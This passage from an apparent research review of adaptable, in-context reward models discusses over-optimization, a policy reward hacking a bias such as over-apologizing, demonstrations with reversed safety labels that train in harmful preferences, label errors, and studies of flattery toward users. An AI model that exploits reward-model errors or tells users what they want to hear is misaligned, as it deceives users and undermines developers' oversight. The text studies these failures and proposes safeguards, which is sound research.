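The logarithm appears because M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2 log n) above average. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40% if every answer is relevant. In experiments over that range, the best gold score was nearly linear in √(log M).

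The formula does not apply directly to ICRM, which uses what it learned from some answers to judge others. But it still suggests caution about optimizing strongly toward one person's taste, because ICRM learns what makes a good answer in general from a large training set, but might learn a particular user's preferences from eight examples.

### Overconfidence is a different problem

Hong and colleagues argue that ICRM's KL penalty reduces over-optimization, by which they mean that a reward model's predicted probabilities approach 1 on its training pairs. The penalty does limit this, because the loss is minimized at a finite score difference.

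But limiting score differences doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a mistake. If a reward model scores apologies too highly, they can still be the highest-scoring answers after all the differences shrink. If the differences all shrink by the same factor, GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation. The penalty could still help by changing what the reward model learns, but that would need to be tested separately.

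Researchers could test the penalty with the method of Gao and colleagues. They could use several gold models with different standards to label the demonstrations and training pairs, then optimize one policy for each standard. If ICRM's gold scores peaked later or higher than those of a Bradley–Terry model with the same backbone and demonstrations, the penalty would be helping. The math experiment offers only weak evidence. Accuracy rose without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, but the reported figures may be each policy's best result during training, which would hide a later decline.

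Adaptable reward models might also make over-optimization easier to correct. A developer who notices that the policy constantly apologizes could add preference examples in which a direct answer beats an apologetic one, without retraining the reward model. The results on PreferenceHack suggest that examples can counter a known bias. However, the policy may learn to exploit another error in the reward model, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that even repeated retraining on new human feedback brings diminishing gains.

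### Demonstrations of harmful standards

Demonstrations with reversed safety labels can make ICRM score harmful answers above safe ones. Reinforcement learning on these scores could train the same preference into the policy's weights, where it could remain after the demonstrations were removed.

Someone who can run reinforcement learning could do similar damage by training a static reward model on reversed labels. Adaptable reward models add the most danger when a service runs the training and lets customers supply the preference examples, because a customer would need only a few examples and no access to the reward model's weights.

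Hong and colleagues propose restricting access to harmful demonstrations, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters or refusal rules active in the finished system, whatever preference the reward model has inferred. They did not test these safeguards.

Screening the demonstrations for harmful content would not be enough, because even helpful answers to harmless questions made ICRM less accurate on harmful requests. A service would also have to test the reward model on a fixed set of harmful prompts each time a customer changed the demonstrations.

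### Mistaken labels

People also give the wrong labels by accident, and they may not notice when a label is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so people might catch more mistakes on a review screen that does.

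A moderate number of wrong labels barely affects static reward models. Wu trained two small models after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. Swapping 10% lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% wrong labels for one model and 33% for the other. At 50%, using the reward model to choose among up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, even though its scores for the chosen answers kept rising with the number of candidates.

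A static reward model can average out many labelling mistakes over thousands of pairs, but an adaptable one has only a few examples of each user's taste. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a set of eight demonstrations contains at least one mistake 57% of the time. In P-TTT, one wrong label among four similar demonstrations halves the shift in the scores. Mistakes matter more when a reward model follows its labels more closely, unless it can also detect a label that doesn't fit the others.

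A mislabeled comparison does more harm in reinforcement learning if every score uses the same context set, because the mistake then affects the whole training run. Drawing a new set from a larger pool for each batch would limit any one label's effect to some of the batches. A developer could also remove each comparison in turn and ask the user to repeat any whose removal changes the scores a lot.

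### Rewarding flattery

A user who believes that vitamin C cures colds may choose answers that agree with this belief and consider them accurate. "The user prefers accurate answers" and "the user prefers answers that confirm their beliefs" then predict the same choices, so more examples of this kind cannot show which one is correct. A pooled reward model has some protection because the choices of people with opposite beliefs partly cancel out, but a reward model that adapts to one person lacks this protection.

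No study here measures flattery in policies trained with an adaptable reward model, but research on chatbots provides related evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement with claims that chatbots should question or correct. Adding a short profile of the simulated user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. Adding a different user's profile made little difference.

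Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether the rubric used in training can encourage flattery. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. The judge's written rubrics emphasized either a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. Across 20 values, rubrics that emphasized the value led to an average of 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that emphasized the opposite. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 training steps and reached its full size by step 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage flattery, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

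People do not always prefer the more agreeable answer. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, slightly favouring the less agreeable answer. The risk of rewarding flattery therefore depends on who supplies the demonstrations and what they are asked to judge. If a user prefers polite correction to agreement, including a few examples of that preference would at least give the reward model evidence against flattery.

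### Who should set the standard?

The main argument for letting people supply their own standards is that a single standard imposes the preferences of someone, usually the majority or whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. A school might want a tutor that gives hints before solutions, while an engineer wants the solution immediately. With an adaptable reward model, each could supply examples of what they prefer without overriding the other's preferences. The examples are also readable, so parents or teachers could inspect and dispute the school's choices.

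There may be no adequate general judge of personalization. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about how well answers suited a user. Reward models trained on their ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings. The paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge, and suggests reward models that adapt to individual preferences.

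But people don't always choose what is good for them, and some answers affect other people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) argues that personalization should do more than mirror a user's preferences and values, for example by introducing other perspectives in political discussions. Users have a strong claim to decide how long or formal their answers are, but a much weaker one to decide whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, and their preferences don't affect whether a statement is true.

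This suggests letting demonstrations control only some qualities of an answer. For example, any answer that fails a safety check could get a lower reward than every answer that passes, whatever the demonstrations favour. A verifier could set a similar limit on factual errors for questions with known answers. Adding a fixed safety score to the adaptable score would not be enough, because the demonstrations could outweigh it. If a harmful answer gets +5 from the demonstrations and −3 from the safety model, its total is 2, while a refusal that gets −5 and +3 totals −2.

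The safety check must not receive the demonstrations as input, or they could change the safety limits as well. Developers would still have to settle disagreements about those limits, but they could leave choices such as length and tone to users. A fixed check can also make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit, so developers would need to test it on the policy's latest answers throughout training.
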